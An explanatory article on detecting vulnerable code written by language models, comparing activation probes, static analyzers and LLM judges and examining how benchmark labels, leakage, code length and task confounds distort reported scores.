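# Activation probes, static analyzers and LLM judges for detecting vulnerable code written by language models

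## How the three kinds of detector work

Language models write a growing share of production software, and some of their code passes its functional tests but contains a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an attacker read, change or destroy data. Engineers sort vulnerabilities by type in a public catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). A second catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), lists each vulnerability disclosed in a real product under its own number. In *SPLASH*, Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026) tested working programs from eleven open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), and between 24 and 60% of each model's programs failed a security test.

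Three kinds of detector can flag insecure code without running it. An activation probe is a small classifier trained on the numbers a language model computes internally while it processes text. A static analyzer is a program that searches source code for known insecure patterns or data flows. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to say whether code is vulnerable. No published study seems to have run all three on the same generated programs. The closest studies compare two of the three, or compare all three on functions from existing open-source projects, as *REVA* (Lbath and Amini, 2026) does.

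Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant for a function that looks up a user by name. The assistant might return this, in Python with the Flask web framework:

```python
def find_user():
    username = request.args.get("username")
    db = sqlite3.connect("app.db")
    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + username + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchone()
```

For ordinary names it works. But the fourth line pastes whatever the visitor typed into a command for the database. A visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` turns the condition into one that holds for every row, and the function returns somebody else's record. This is SQL injection, CWE-89. The repair changes two lines:

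```python
    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (username,)).fetchone()
```

The question mark is a placeholder for the value of `username`, which the database then treats as data and never as part of the command. Query parameters like this are the standard fix. CodeQL, GitHub's static analyzer, recommends them in *Database query built from user-controlled sources*.

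### Probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are chunks such as `SELECT` or `username`. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation or hidden state. In a model with seven billion parameters, this vector typically has a few thousand entries. To probe `find_user`, an engineer picks a layer L, feeds the function to the model, whose weights stay fixed, and records that layer's vectors h₁ to hₙ for the n tokens.

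Functions differ in length, but the probe needs an input of fixed size, so the engineer pools the n vectors into a single vector h. Mean pooling averages them. Maximum pooling keeps the largest value of each entry across all tokens. Last-token pooling keeps only hₙ, which can work because each activation in these models depends on all the tokens before it. The choice matters for a flaw like this one, which sits in a single line. Mean pooling dilutes the signal from the concatenation by averaging it with the rest of the function, while maximum pooling keeps large values from any token, including values unrelated to security.

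The probe then computes

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here w holds one weight for each entry of h, b is a constant, and the sigmoid function σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. In an invented example that is used again below, w·h + b is 2.2 for the concatenated query, which makes p 0.90, and 0.85 for the repaired version, which makes p 0.70. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives the same definition for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks rather than vulnerable code, and adds a final step that raises a flag when the score is above a chosen threshold.

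Fitting w and b takes functions with known labels, y = 1 for vulnerable and y = 0 for secure. Regularised logistic regression looks for the values that minimise

−Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ] + λ‖w‖².

The sum runs over the training functions and grows whenever the probe gives a secure function a high p or a vulnerable one a low p. The last term penalises large weights. Without it, a probe with thousands of weights could memorise a few hundred training functions.

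Researchers can't tell from theory which layer a probe should read, so they try many and choose by cross-validation. They split the training data into, say, five folds, fit the probe on four and score it on the fifth, repeat until each fold has been the test set once, and average the scores. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, used this method to compare layers, four pooling methods and three penalty strengths, and kept the combination that most reliably ranked vulnerable functions above secure ones. The probes in *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) read whichever layer gives the smallest loss.

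`find_user` and its repaired version share nearly all their text, so a split that puts one in the training set and the other in the test set doesn't measure performance on unseen code. *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* (Melo, Catarino and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps both members of a pair in the same fold. Wiryadi goes further and keeps all the code from each software project on one side of the split.

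A linear probe gives each entry of h one fixed weight, which is sometimes not enough to detect a vulnerability. For example, a hard-coded constant is safe in a database query but unsafe as an encryption key, and the reverse is true of a value that changes at run time. If one entry of h tracked "constant or not" and another tracked "query or key", no pair of fixed weights would get all four cases right. A two-layer network can get them right because it computes several weighted sums, sets the negative ones to zero, and takes a weighted sum of the results, which lets the effect of one entry depend on another. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy, 2026) tries both kinds of probe and uses cross-validation to choose between them. Success of the linear probe indicates that the information lies along a direction in the activations, while the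 network can also detect information that the model encodes nonlinearly.

Melo and colleagues deliberately use only linear probes. A more powerful probe may combine weak, scattered signals or memorise the training labels, and in either case its accuracy reveals little about how the model represents security. For someone who only wants to detect vulnerable code, memorisation is still a problem, but combining weak signals hardly matters. Lbath and Amini use a far more flexible attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token before pooling them. It reads four layers at once and has about 570,000 trainable parameters, a tiny fraction of the number in the underlying model.

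A high probe score shows that the model's activations contain something that correlates with the label, but not that the model uses it. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) make this distinction in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* and explain that showing use would require an intervention, such as shifting the activations along w and checking whether the model's answer changes. The probe may also be detecting something other than security. Fixes tend to add code, so a probe trained on vulnerable functions and their fixes may partly detect code length.

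### Static analyzers

A static analyzer first parses the source into a syntax tree. In the tree for `find_user`, the fourth line is an assignment. Its right-hand side is a nested addition whose leaves are two string constants and the name `username`. The analyzer then uses rules to search the tree.

Bandit, an analyzer for Python, walks the tree and runs a set of security checks on it. Its check *B608* looks for strings that resemble SQL statements and are built with `+`, `%`, `.format` or an f-string. It matches the fourth line but not the repaired one. B608 reports low confidence by default and, according to Bandit's source code on GitHub, medium confidence when the string sits directly inside a call to `execute`. Our function stores the string in a variable first, so the finding should stay at low confidence. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and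 colleagues, 2026) counts only Bandit alerts of medium or higher severity and confidence, which would exclude this one.

Semgrep works from declarative rules that look much like the code they match. A rule for the example could read:

```
$Q = $A + $B
...
$DB.execute($Q)
```

Names with a dollar sign stand for any expression, and the dots stand for any statements in between. This version would also match a query built from two harmless constants, because a pattern describes the shape of the code and not where the data comes from.

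CodeQL first turns the codebase into a database that, according to its documentation, holds the syntax tree, a control flow graph and a data flow graph, which records how values travel between parts of a program. A query over this database specifies sources, where untrusted data enters, and sinks, where such data does harm. In our example, the sink is the command that `db.execute` runs, and the source is `request.args`, a typical one. GitHub's *CodeQL zero to hero part 3* (2024) illustrates sources with a line almost identical to our second. Taint tracking follows the untrusted value from `request.args` into `username`, through the concatenation into `query`, and on into `execute`, and CodeQL reports the complete path. In the repaired version the value still reaches `execute`, but as a parameter and not as part of the command, so CodeQL reports no path. Analysis within one function is fast.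 Following data across a whole program takes more time and memory, and the documentation advises narrower sources and sinks for that case.

In the GitHub issue thread *Python SQL Injection not being detected for CWE-089*, a user complained that Bandit, a pattern matcher, flagged a function that assembles an SQL string, while CodeQL, a data-flow analyzer, reported nothing. The reply from the CodeQL side was that building such a string is harmless unless it contains user-controlled data and somebody executes it. After the user supplied more detail, a CodeQL maintainer added that the analyzer did not yet seem to model DataFrames, the data tables of the Python library Pandas, and that this was at least one reason for the missing alert. A pattern matcher tends to raise extra alarms, while a data-flow analyzer can miss a real path if its lists of sources, sinks and libraries are incomplete.

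Neither does well when the flaw is something the programmer left out. Sternfeld and colleagues give two versions of a function that unpacks a tar archive. The secure version checks that every file will land inside the destination folder and raises an error otherwise. The vulnerable version lacks this check, so a malicious archive can overwrite files elsewhere on the machine. Both end with the same call, `tar.extractall(dest_path)`. A rule that matches the call flags both, and a rule that tries to exempt the safe version has to recognise every way of writing the check. Taint tracking helps when the missing step is cleaning a value between a known source and a known sink, which is the kind of flaw that CodeQL's *SQL query built from user-controlled sources* targets. It helps much less when nothing in the code looks wrong, as in a function that deletes an invoice without checking that it belongs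 to the person who requested the deletion. Lunghi and colleagues list missing authorization checks, flaws in business logic and flaws that depend on run-time behaviour among the things that pattern rules cannot detect.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge needs only a prompt, not rules or a labelled training set. Rahman and colleagues use a short one: "Does this implementation contain a security vulnerability? Answer with Yes or No only." The prompt does not name a weakness type, since that would reveal part of the answer. They also blank out the code's comments first, so that a comment such as "prevent path traversal" cannot mislead the judge when the code does not prevent it.

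Researchers read an LLM judge's answer in several ways. In the simplest, the model writes its answer as text and a script searches it for the verdict. Cichoń and Dmitruk require a fixed verdict line at the top of each answer, sample three answers per function and use the majority verdict.

The second reading skips the generated text. Before a model writes a word it assigns a probability to every possible next token, computed from raw scores called logits. From these one can form

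v = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

Suppose the judge assigns a probability of 0.30 to Yes and 0.50 to No for the concatenated query, and 0.20 to Yes and 0.60 to No for the repaired one. No is the more probable answer for both, so the written verdicts are the same. But the ratio v is 0.375 for the concatenated query and 0.25 for the repaired one, which correctly ranks the concatenated query as more likely to be vulnerable. Computing v requires token probabilities, which a commercial interface may not offer.

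A judge can also reason through the code step by step before giving its verdict, for example by tracing where `username` comes from and what reaches the database. In this chain-of-thought setting, researchers can again use either the written verdict or the probability at that point. Reasoning generates many more tokens, and an output limit set too low can cut the text off before the verdict.

Rahman and colleagues also use a reviewing model to score code without asking it for a verdict. They give it the function under two instructions, one to review for security and one to review for readability and style, and measure how probable each token of the original code would be if the model wrote the code out again. The "audit pressure" on a token is its log-probability under the style instruction minus its log-probability under the security instruction. On `find_user`, the pressure should peak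 at the concatenation, where a security review makes a question mark more likely. They add up the positive values within each statement and use the highest total as the program's score, so the method also flags a line.

### Whose activations, and when

"A probe on a language model" can mean two different set-ups. In the first, the probe reads the activations of the model that writes the code. The model already computes these as it writes, so the probe is the only extra computation, as Kramár and colleagues point out for their own monitor. But reading the activations requires access to the model's weights or at least its internals, and the companies that sell the most widely used coding agents do not give customers that access.

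Wiryadi instead runs an open-weight model as a reviewer. The reviewer reads the finished function, and the probe reads the reviewer's activations. This works on code from any source, including a closed model, but it requires one extra forward pass, the single run through the network that produces the activations. Lbath and Amini also include in the reviewer's prompt a description of the likely threats to the module, Semgrep's findings and the places that call the function. Their method generates no text, but it needs the reviewer's hidden states, so a team has to host its own reviewer.

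A generator's activations at the end of the prompt can only show a tendency to write vulnerable code, because `find_user` does not exist yet and the model might still write it with or without the vulnerability, whereas a reviewer's activations describe code that is already there. A good result for one set-up is therefore no evidence for the other, and a w fitted to one model's activations does not carry over to another model.

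| Detector | What it needs | Earliest point at which it can act |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-end probe on the generator | The generator's internals | Before the first token of code |
| Probe on the generator while it writes | The generator's internals | At each new token |
| Static analyzer | Source code that parses | After a completed line |
| Probe on a reviewer model | The code, and the reviewer's internals | Normally once the function is complete |
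| LLM judge | The code; for the yes/no probability, also token probabilities | Normally once the function is complete |

Sternfeld and colleagues train prompt-end probes on the activation at the prompt's last token. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* uses linear probes while the model is writing. When the current activation resembles those that precede a given type of vulnerability, the method adds a correction to it. Static analyzers can also run during writing. Lunghi and colleagues run Semgrep each time the model finishes a line, provided the partial program parses. If Semgrep raises an alert, they delete the offending code and let the model continue with the warning in its context. On `find_user`, a rule like Bandit's could fire after the fourth line, but a taint query could fire only after the fifth, which contains the sink.

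The detectors can also be used together. Kramár and colleagues rely on the probe alone in clear cases and pass a request to a language model only when the probe's score falls between two thresholds.

### The metrics, on ten programs

Studies report their results in half a dozen different measures, and a number in one says little about a number in another. Take five tasks, each with a vulnerable and a repaired version, and suppose a detector gives these ten programs the following scores:

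| Task | Vulnerable version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| SQL lookup | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Archive extraction | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Password hashing | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Shell command | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| HTML page | 0.20 | 0.48 |

The reference labels in the header have to come from a security oracle, which is a source other than the detector. The oracle can be a security test, a working exploit, a human reviewer or a validated judge.

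Set the threshold at 0.5. The detector flags four programs, three of them vulnerable.

- Recall is the share of insecure code that it flags: 3 of 5, or 60%.
- Precision is the share of flagged code that is insecure: 3 of 4, or 75%.
- The false positive rate is the share of secure code that it flags: 1 of 5, or 20%.

Accuracy, the share of all ten samples that the detector labels correctly, is 70%. Some papers report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.67 here. All of these measures change with the threshold. At a threshold of 0.42, the detector also catches the shell command, and recall rises to 80%, but the false positive rate doubles to 40% and precision drops to 67%. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all the code checked that is insecure, which is half in this table and usually much lower in practice.

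AUROC, which some papers call AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable program scores above a randomly chosen secure one. Computing it doesn't require a threshold. For example, five vulnerable and five secure programs make 25 vulnerable-secure pairs. If the vulnerable program scores higher in 17 of them, the AUROC is 0.68. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

The paired win-rate uses only the five of those 25 combinations that compare a vulnerable program with its own repair. The detector gets four right and fails on the HTML page, so its win-rate is 80%, where chance is 50%. In this table, the paired win-rate is an easier test than AUROC because the task contributes equally to the scores of both versions of a program. The SQL lookup scores high even after the repair, but this doesn't lower the paired win-rate because the vulnerable version scores higher.

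A stricter paired measure, pair-correct, counts a pair only when the detector flags the vulnerable version and clears the repaired one. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector does this for archive extraction and password hashing, so its pair-correct is 40%, compared with a win-rate of 80% from the same scores. A detector that decided each program by a coin toss would get 25% on average.

Written verdicts can produce ties, as when a judge gives the verdict No for both versions. Wiryadi drops exact ties when computing a win-rate, whereas Cichoń and Dmitruk count each one as a coin flip. If a judge ties on most pairs, dropping the ties bases the win-rate on the few pairs that remain, while counting them as coin flips pulls it towards 50% regardless of how the judge does on those remaining pairs.

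## Benchmarks and where their security labels come from

The table header in the worked example gave the labels for its ten programs, but in a real study someone has to supply them, and the labeling method limits what the scores can mean. Most labels come from security fixes in open-source projects, tests that attack the program, human reviewers or static analyzers.

### Security fixes in open-source projects

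Researchers find commits in which maintainers repaired a vulnerability, and label the changed function vulnerable before the commit and secure after it. This gives them thousands of real flaws with little effort, in pairs much like `find_user` and its repair, but nearly all of the flaws are in code that people wrote.

Commits that fix a vulnerability often change other code too. A developer who adds a missing bounds check may also adjust the functions that call the repaired one, or tidy some spacing. BigVul, a widely used C/C++ dataset, and several others label every function changed by such a commit as vulnerable. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) estimated how often these labels are correct. Annotators checked 50 functions labelled vulnerable per dataset against the commit message, the CVE and the developers' discussion, though for some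 datasets the paper reuses figures from an earlier check of the same kind. Only 25% of BigVul's labels were correct, and the best of the older automatically labelled datasets reached 60%. Devign, another popular dataset, reached 24% even though people had labelled it. They judged whole commits, often wrongly, and the dataset then applied each commit's label to every function it changed. *CleanVul* (2024) found that 28.7% of functions taken straight from fixing commits were genuinely vulnerable, which rose to 90.6% after a language model had filtered them.

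Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul to fix this. They merged four older datasets and kept a vulnerable function only if its commit changed no other function, or if the description in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) pointed to it. Their annotators agreed with 86% of the labels from the first rule and 92% from the second. PrimeVul has 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 benign C/C++ functions from 755 projects, covers 140 CWEs, and includes 5,480 pairs whose two versions share at least 80% of their text. Studies that use PrimeVul may use quite different parts of it. Cichoń and Dmitruk drew 200 pairs from the paired test split, while *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which gives LLM judges evidence from static analysis, kept the 187 pairs with short functions and flaws visible within one function.

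In the best-known PrimeVul result, from 2024, StarCoder2, a model with seven billion parameters, trained on BigVul and scored an F1 of 68.26% on BigVul but only 3.09% on PrimeVul. Training on PrimeVul instead raised the PrimeVul score to 18.05%, so bad training data explains part of the drop but not most of it. Duplication inflated the older scores. Exact copies of training functions made up 12.7% of the vulnerable functions in BigVul's test set and 18.9% in that of another dataset, CVEfixes. Part of the drop also occurs because only 2.7% of the functions in PrimeVul's test set are vulnerable, and F1 falls as vulnerable code gets rarer even if recall and the false positive rate stay the same. A detector that flagged nothing would be 97.3% accurate on that test set, slightly better than StarCoder2. But the model also did worse on pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions, where half the functions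 are always vulnerable. Its pair-correct score, the share of pairs in which it labeled both versions correctly, fell from 35.2% when trained and tested on BigVul to 2.3% when trained and tested on PrimeVul, mostly because it labeled both versions safe. The models tested are now old, but the finding about the data still applies to anyone who trains a detector on BigVul.

Most of the probe studies use smaller sets. SVEN has 803 vulnerable functions and their fixes, 417 in C/C++ and 386 in Python, from nine CWEs. Ding and colleagues report that its makers hand-checked functions from older datasets and that 94% of the labels are correct. Melo and colleagues describe the C pairs they took from SVEN as synthetic, which conflicts with that account. Wiryadi trains on the Python part, limited to path traversal, command injection, cross-site scripting and SQL injection. The test data are Python vulnerabilities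 from PatchEval, a benchmark for models that repair real CVEs. Of these, 169 share a weakness type with the training data and 234 do not. The fix changes a single function in 147 of the 234, so those give the cleanest comparison.

For C, Melo and colleagues add 1,618 pairs from DeltaSecommits, a curated collection of fixes from the NVD and a second public database, and 4,101 pairs from PreciseBugs, which cover nine CWEs. PreciseBugs seems to come from the collection that *PreciseBugCollector* (Ye, 2023) describes. That collection contains over a million artificial bugs and 12,602 from public bug records, but Melo and colleagues say that their pairs are real fixes.

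Cichoń and Dmitruk pooled 5,705 C/C++ pairs from several sources. For 1,541 of them, someone reproduced the flaw by running the program, so the label doesn't rest on a commit alone. For the rest, as is usual, "secure" only means free of one known flaw. Some functions are vulnerable only because of how other code calls them, so a detector that reads the function alone could get them right only by luck.

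The choice of secure examples matters as much as the choice of vulnerable ones. *Look Here, Then Decide* (2026) tests a small classifier on 71 vulnerable C/C++ functions. The classifier's AUROC is 0.73 when the secure examples are 200 unrelated benign functions and 0.56 when they are the patched versions of the same 71 functions. AUROCs from these two designs are therefore not comparable.

### Generated programs with tests

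Code that a model has just written has no later fix to derive a label from, so its strongest labels come from tests. Researchers give the model a task, run functional tests to check that the program works, and then run security tests that try to exploit it. A working program that fails a security test has a demonstrable flaw, but passing shows only that it withstood the attacks included in the tests.

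CWEval pairs each of its tasks with both kinds of test. According to Sternfeld and colleagues, it covers 31 CWEs in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python, with 19 to 25 per language. SecCodePLT also has executable tests. According to *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026), it began in Python, and a revised version renamed SeCodePLT adds C/C++ and Java. Rahman and colleagues combine tasks from CWEval and SecCodePLT with 16 of their own, which gives them 899 tasks and 63,684 programs from twelve models. Their prompts never mention a weakness type or a security requirement. This makes the label debatable on some tasks, because the security test checks for a requirement that the prompt did not state and that is hard to infer from the code alone, which is all the detector sees.

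Lunghi and colleagues use three Python benchmarks, chosen for how well analyzer alerts match real insecurity. SecEvalPlus has 140 tasks with functional and security tests, aimed at the CWE Top 25, a list of the most dangerous weakness types. Many of the flaws it tests for leave no pattern for an analyzer to match. Each BaxBench task is to write a whole backend application, which is tested by running exploits against the live server. BaxBench covers several languages, but Lunghi and colleagues keep only the 84 Python tasks that need a single file.

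Their third benchmark, RiskyPy, has 73 tasks covering 18 CWEs, and its security labels come from an LLM judge that they validated against human annotations. The labels do not depend on static analyzers, but RiskyPy includes only tasks for which Bandit or Semgrep flagged a trial model's solution. An analyzer's recall is therefore likely to be higher on RiskyPy than on generated code in general.

### Human review

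A reviewer can label code that has no tests, and can notice a missing check that a test author forgot to test for. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, built a reviewer-labelled corpus of 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o, ten for each of 108 tasks. The tasks come from LLMSecEval and SecurityEval, two older sets of security-sensitive prompts. GPT-4o criticised and revised its own code before the review. One reviewer then labelled all the programs and found 39% vulnerable.

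A second reviewer independently labelled one program per task. The two reviewers' labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is high, but it was measured on 108 programs, and ten answers to one prompt are far from independent.

The reviewers judged only the weakness that each task targets. A program labelled secure may therefore contain some other flaw, and a detector that correctly flags it is scored as giving a false positive. Security tests aimed at a single CWE have the same problem. Rahman and colleagues reduce it for static analyzers by checking whether an alert names the task's own CWE. This correction can't be applied when an LLM judge answers only yes or no, because the answer doesn't identify the flaw.

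### Analyzer alerts as labels

The easiest way to label a large amount of generated code is to run an analyzer over it, and many studies do. Firouzi and Ghafari reviewed nine papers on secure code generation from leading software engineering venues in 2025. Eight evaluated the code with static analysis tools, and four of those eight included no manual inspection.

CyberSecEval, the standard example, derives prompts from vulnerable code in open-source repositories and uses static analysis to decide whether a model's answer is secure. Sternfeld and colleagues cite a finding that CyberSecEval's own analyzer can reproduce fewer than a third of the benchmark's vulnerable samples.

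Labels from a static analyzer may be good enough for a rough comparison of two code generators, but they fail when an analyzer is one of the detectors being tested. In an invented set of 100 programs, 40 are insecure. An analyzer flags 20 programs, 12 of them insecure. An LLM judge flags 36, 30 of them insecure. Both detectors flag 10 of the same programs.

| Detector | Against the true labels | Against the analyzer's alerts |
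|---|---|---|
| Analyzer | Recall 30%, precision 60% | Recall 100%, precision 100% |
| LLM judge | Recall 75%, precision 83% | Recall 50%, precision 28% |

The judge is a much better detector than the analyzer, but it looks far worse when the analyzer's alerts are used as labels. Each flaw that only the judge catches counts as a false positive, and each of the analyzer's false alarms that the judge avoids counts as a miss. A probe trained on these labels would learn to imitate the analyzer, including its mistakes.

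A vote among several analyzers doesn't solve this. *LLMVul* (Farhad and Dass, 2026) collects 21,430 C/C++ functions from GitHub commits that show signs of an AI assistant, such as a co-author tag. This is production code, which the test-based benchmarks lack. The functions are labeled using Semgrep, Flawfinder (which looks for risky function calls) and 54 regular expressions. A function is labeled vulnerable if at least two of these tools flag it and safe if none does, and it is dropped if only one does. Under this rule, none of the three tools can raise a false alarm on a function labeled safe, because any flag would have removed that label.

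Two raters then checked 100 of the flagged functions by hand, with a kappa of 0.79. Kappa measures agreement between the raters, not how often the tools were right. Checking flagged functions also can't reveal the flaws the tools missed, which are among the 17,211 functions labelled safe.

Lunghi and colleagues show how large the distortion can be. On RiskyPy, their analyzer-guided methods of writing code significantly raised the share of programs that worked and triggered no alerts in all 12 comparisons. According to the benchmark's independent judge, security improved significantly in only 2 of the 12.

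A milder version of the problem affects LLM judges. If a language model supplied the labels, as on RiskyPy, or filtered them, as in CleanVul, a judge built on a similar model may make the same mistakes and get an inflated score. Human validation of the labelling model reduces this risk but can't eliminate it.

### Leakage between training and test data

Even with correct labels, a detector's score can be misleading if the detector was trained on the test code. Exact copies are the simplest case. DiverseVul was deduplicated, but 3.3% of its vulnerable test functions still had copies in the training set because copies with different spacing were not counted as duplicates. Ding and colleagues remove spacing before comparing functions.

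Near-copies are more common. Developers often fix the same mistake in several functions in one commit, and a random split scatters those functions across the training and test sets. Functions from one project also share names, helper functions and style, so a detector may learn that a certain codebase tends to be vulnerable. Ding and colleagues keep all functions from a commit in the same set, with the oldest 80% of functions in the training set and the newest 10% in the test set. Wiryadi groups functions by project, which better prevents a detector from relying on shared style but ignores dates. Melo and colleagues only keep the two versions of a function together, which can leave other functions from the same project in both sets.

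A different problem arises when one version of a function is in the training set and the other is in the test set. A detector that has memorised the vulnerable version will tend to label the nearly identical fix as vulnerable too, which can make its score too low. A sufficiently flexible detector could instead learn that a near-copy of a training function always has the opposite label, which would make its score too high. Both effects make the score a poor measure of how well the detector recognises vulnerable code.

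However a benchmark is split, its test examples may already be in the underlying model's pretraining data. Cichoń and Dmitruk point out that most of the public pair benchmarks they use are older than every model they tested, so the pretraining data for any of these models may include the code, the fix and the discussion of both. This affects both a judge's verdict and a probe on the same model's activations.

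### Code length

Long functions have more room for mistakes. *Mitigating fix reversal* (Bian, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorted PrimeVul's training functions by length into five groups of roughly equal size and found that 0.27% of functions in the shortest group were vulnerable, compared with 9.38% in the longest. Ranking functions by length alone, with the longest as most suspicious, gives an AUROC comparable to that of CodeBERT, a small code model trained for the task.

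The fix lengthens the function in 81.1% of PrimeVul's training pairs. A rule that labels longer functions vulnerable therefore ranks at most 18.9% of the pairs correctly, although it does well on single functions. CodeBERT partly follows this rule. Where the fix makes a function more than 15% longer, CodeBERT scores the vulnerable version higher in just 25.8% of pairs. To separate length from content, Bian and colleagues inserted comments without any words into vulnerable functions. In one example, the padding raised CodeBERT's score above the alarm threshold without changing the flaw.

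A detector trained on pairs can instead learn to treat short code as suspicious. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's C/C++ pairs, always labeling the shorter version vulnerable ranks more pairs correctly than any of their probes does, so their length-matched results matter more than their headline results.

Models that read only the start of a function can also miss the code that a fix changes. CodeBERT reads only the first 510 tokens, and in vulnerable functions of more than 4,000 tokens, 79% of the fixes lie entirely beyond that point. In those cases, the model receives the same input for the vulnerable and fixed versions, so it can't tell them apart.

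### Broken programs counted as secure

A function that crashes before it reaches the database can't be exploited through SQL injection, so benchmarks that test only for security count it as secure. This makes a code generator look safer than it is. It also distorts the evaluation of detectors, because a detector that identifies stubs and half-finished code will appear to identify secure code.

In BaxBench, an otherwise complete program can resist exploits simply because it is unreachable. The benchmark's specification requires the server to accept connections from outside its container, but Semgrep has a rule against the setting that allows this. When Lunghi and colleagues passed the alert to the models, they removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, usually leaving a server that could not be reached from outside. The exploits then fail, and so do the functional tests. If only the exploits had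 been run, the change would have looked like a security improvement.

Rahman and colleagues separate insecure code from broken code by defining an insecure program as one that passes every functional test and fails a security test. Sternfeld and colleagues train one probe to predict whether the code will work and another to predict whether it will be both working and secure. Code can fail the second criterion because it is broken or because it is insecure. On the original C prompts in CWEval, 15% of CodeLlama's programs worked and 10% were working and secure. Of the 90% that failed the joint test, about 94% were broken, and the rest worked but were insecure. A probe could do well on such data by predicting only whether the code works.

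### Recognising the task instead of the flaw

Some tasks lead almost every model to write insecure code, while others give a model few ways to introduce a vulnerability. In Rahman and colleagues' data, the task explains 57% of the variance in whether a working program is insecure, and the model that wrote it explains 6%.

Suppose models write ten programs that store passwords, nine of them insecure, and ten that format dates, one of them insecure. A detector scores every program that mentions a password 0.9 and every other program 0.1. Of the 100 possible pairs of one insecure and one secure program, it ranks 81 correctly and 1 incorrectly. The other 18 are ties, which count half, so its AUROC is 0.90. Within either task, its AUROC is 0.5 because it gives all ten programs the same score.

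Such a detector can still help set review priorities. A team with time to review only a tenth of its code could sensibly start with the code that handles passwords. But the detector's score would not change after the developer repaired the flaw, and it can't help in choosing between two versions of the same function. Prompt-end probes are especially exposed to this confound because the task description is the only information available to them.

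Keeping each task entirely within either the training set or the test set helps only partly, because a detector that has learned to associate password code with vulnerabilities will also flag it in a new password task. Comparing programs only with others written for the same task is a more reliable control. Rahman and colleagues do this when they pick the safest of several candidates, and the same comparison is built into pairs of vulnerable and fixed code. Sternfeld and colleagues fit a separate probe for each combination of model, language and CWE, so each probe mostly has to distinguish slightly altered versions of very similar prompts. A study that pools tasks can at least report the performance of a baseline that is given the task but not the code.

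### The benchmarks side by side

Detectors in different rows of this table faced different code and different labels, so their scores don't belong in a single ranking.

| Benchmark | Who wrote the code | Label source | Languages | Detectors tested on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | People | Fixing commits, checked by hand | C/C++, Python | Probes (Melo and colleagues); probes and LLM judges (Wiryadi) |
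| PatchEval | People | Fixes for CVEs | Python in the part used here | Probes and LLM judges (Wiryadi) |
| PrimeVul | People | Fixing commits, filtered by rules | C/C++ | Fine-tuned models and LLM judges (Ding and colleagues); LLM judges with analyzer evidence (*Trusting the Tool*) |
| DeltaSecommits, PreciseBugs | People | Fixing commits | C in the parts used here | Probes (Melo and colleagues) |
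| Pooled pairs | People | Fixing commits; reproduced flaws for 1,541 pairs | C/C++ | Probes and LLM judges (Cichoń and Dmitruk) |
| CWEval | Models | Functional and security tests | C, C++, Go, JavaScript, Python | Prompt-end probes (Sternfeld and colleagues); analyzers, LLM judges and audit pressure (Rahman and colleagues) |
| SecCodePLT | Models | Functional and security tests | Python; C/C++ and Java in the revised version | Analyzers, LLM judges and audit pressure (Rahman and colleagues) |
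| SecEvalPlus | Models | Functional and security tests | Python | Analyzers (Lunghi and colleagues) |
| BaxBench | Models | Functional tests and exploits | Several; Python in the part used here | Analyzers (Lunghi and colleagues) |
| RiskyPy | Models | Validated LLM judge | Python | Analyzers (Lunghi and colleagues) |
| GPT-4o corpus | GPT-4o | Human review of one CWE per task | Python and C, going by its source benchmarks | Analyzers (Firouzi and Ghafari) |
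| LLMVul | AI assistants, going by commit records | Vote of analyzers and patterns | C/C++ | Unsuitable for comparing analyzers with other detectors |
| CyberSecEval | Models | Its own analyzer | Several | Unsuitable for comparing analyzers with other detectors |

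## Probes against the same model's own answer on vulnerable and fixed functions

A team that uses an open-weight model to review code can ask it whether a function is vulnerable, or fit a probe to its activations. Asking needs no labelled data, so a probe is only worth building if it does clearly better. Two studies compare these options on vulnerable functions and their fixed versions. The probe does better in both, but by how much depends heavily on the prompt and on how the researchers read the model's answer.

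### Wiryadi's five reviewer models

In a workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Wiryadi tested Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and 14B (B means billion parameters), DeepSeek-Coder 33B, Devstral-Small and Llama-3.1 8B. Wiryadi trained one linear probe per model on all four Python weakness types from SVEN together.

Maximum pooling did best in cross-validation for four of the models, and a variant that uses a sliding window of 16 tokens did best for Qwen 14B. Averaging over all tokens was not the best for any of them, which makes sense if the evidence sits in a few tokens. Similarly, Lbath and Amini found that accuracy on C/C++ fell by 4.2 points when they replaced their attention pooling with a plain average.

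The easier test used 152 SVEN functions from projects that were not in the training data, with the same four weakness types. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.85 and, at a threshold of 0.5, labelled 72 to 77% of the functions correctly. When Wiryadi asked the same models for a yes-or-no answer, their accuracy was 49 to 52%, about what guessing would give.

Wiryadi then applied the probes, without retraining, to the 234 PatchEval vulnerabilities whose weakness types do not appear in the training data. People wrote this code, and Wiryadi leaves generated code to future work.

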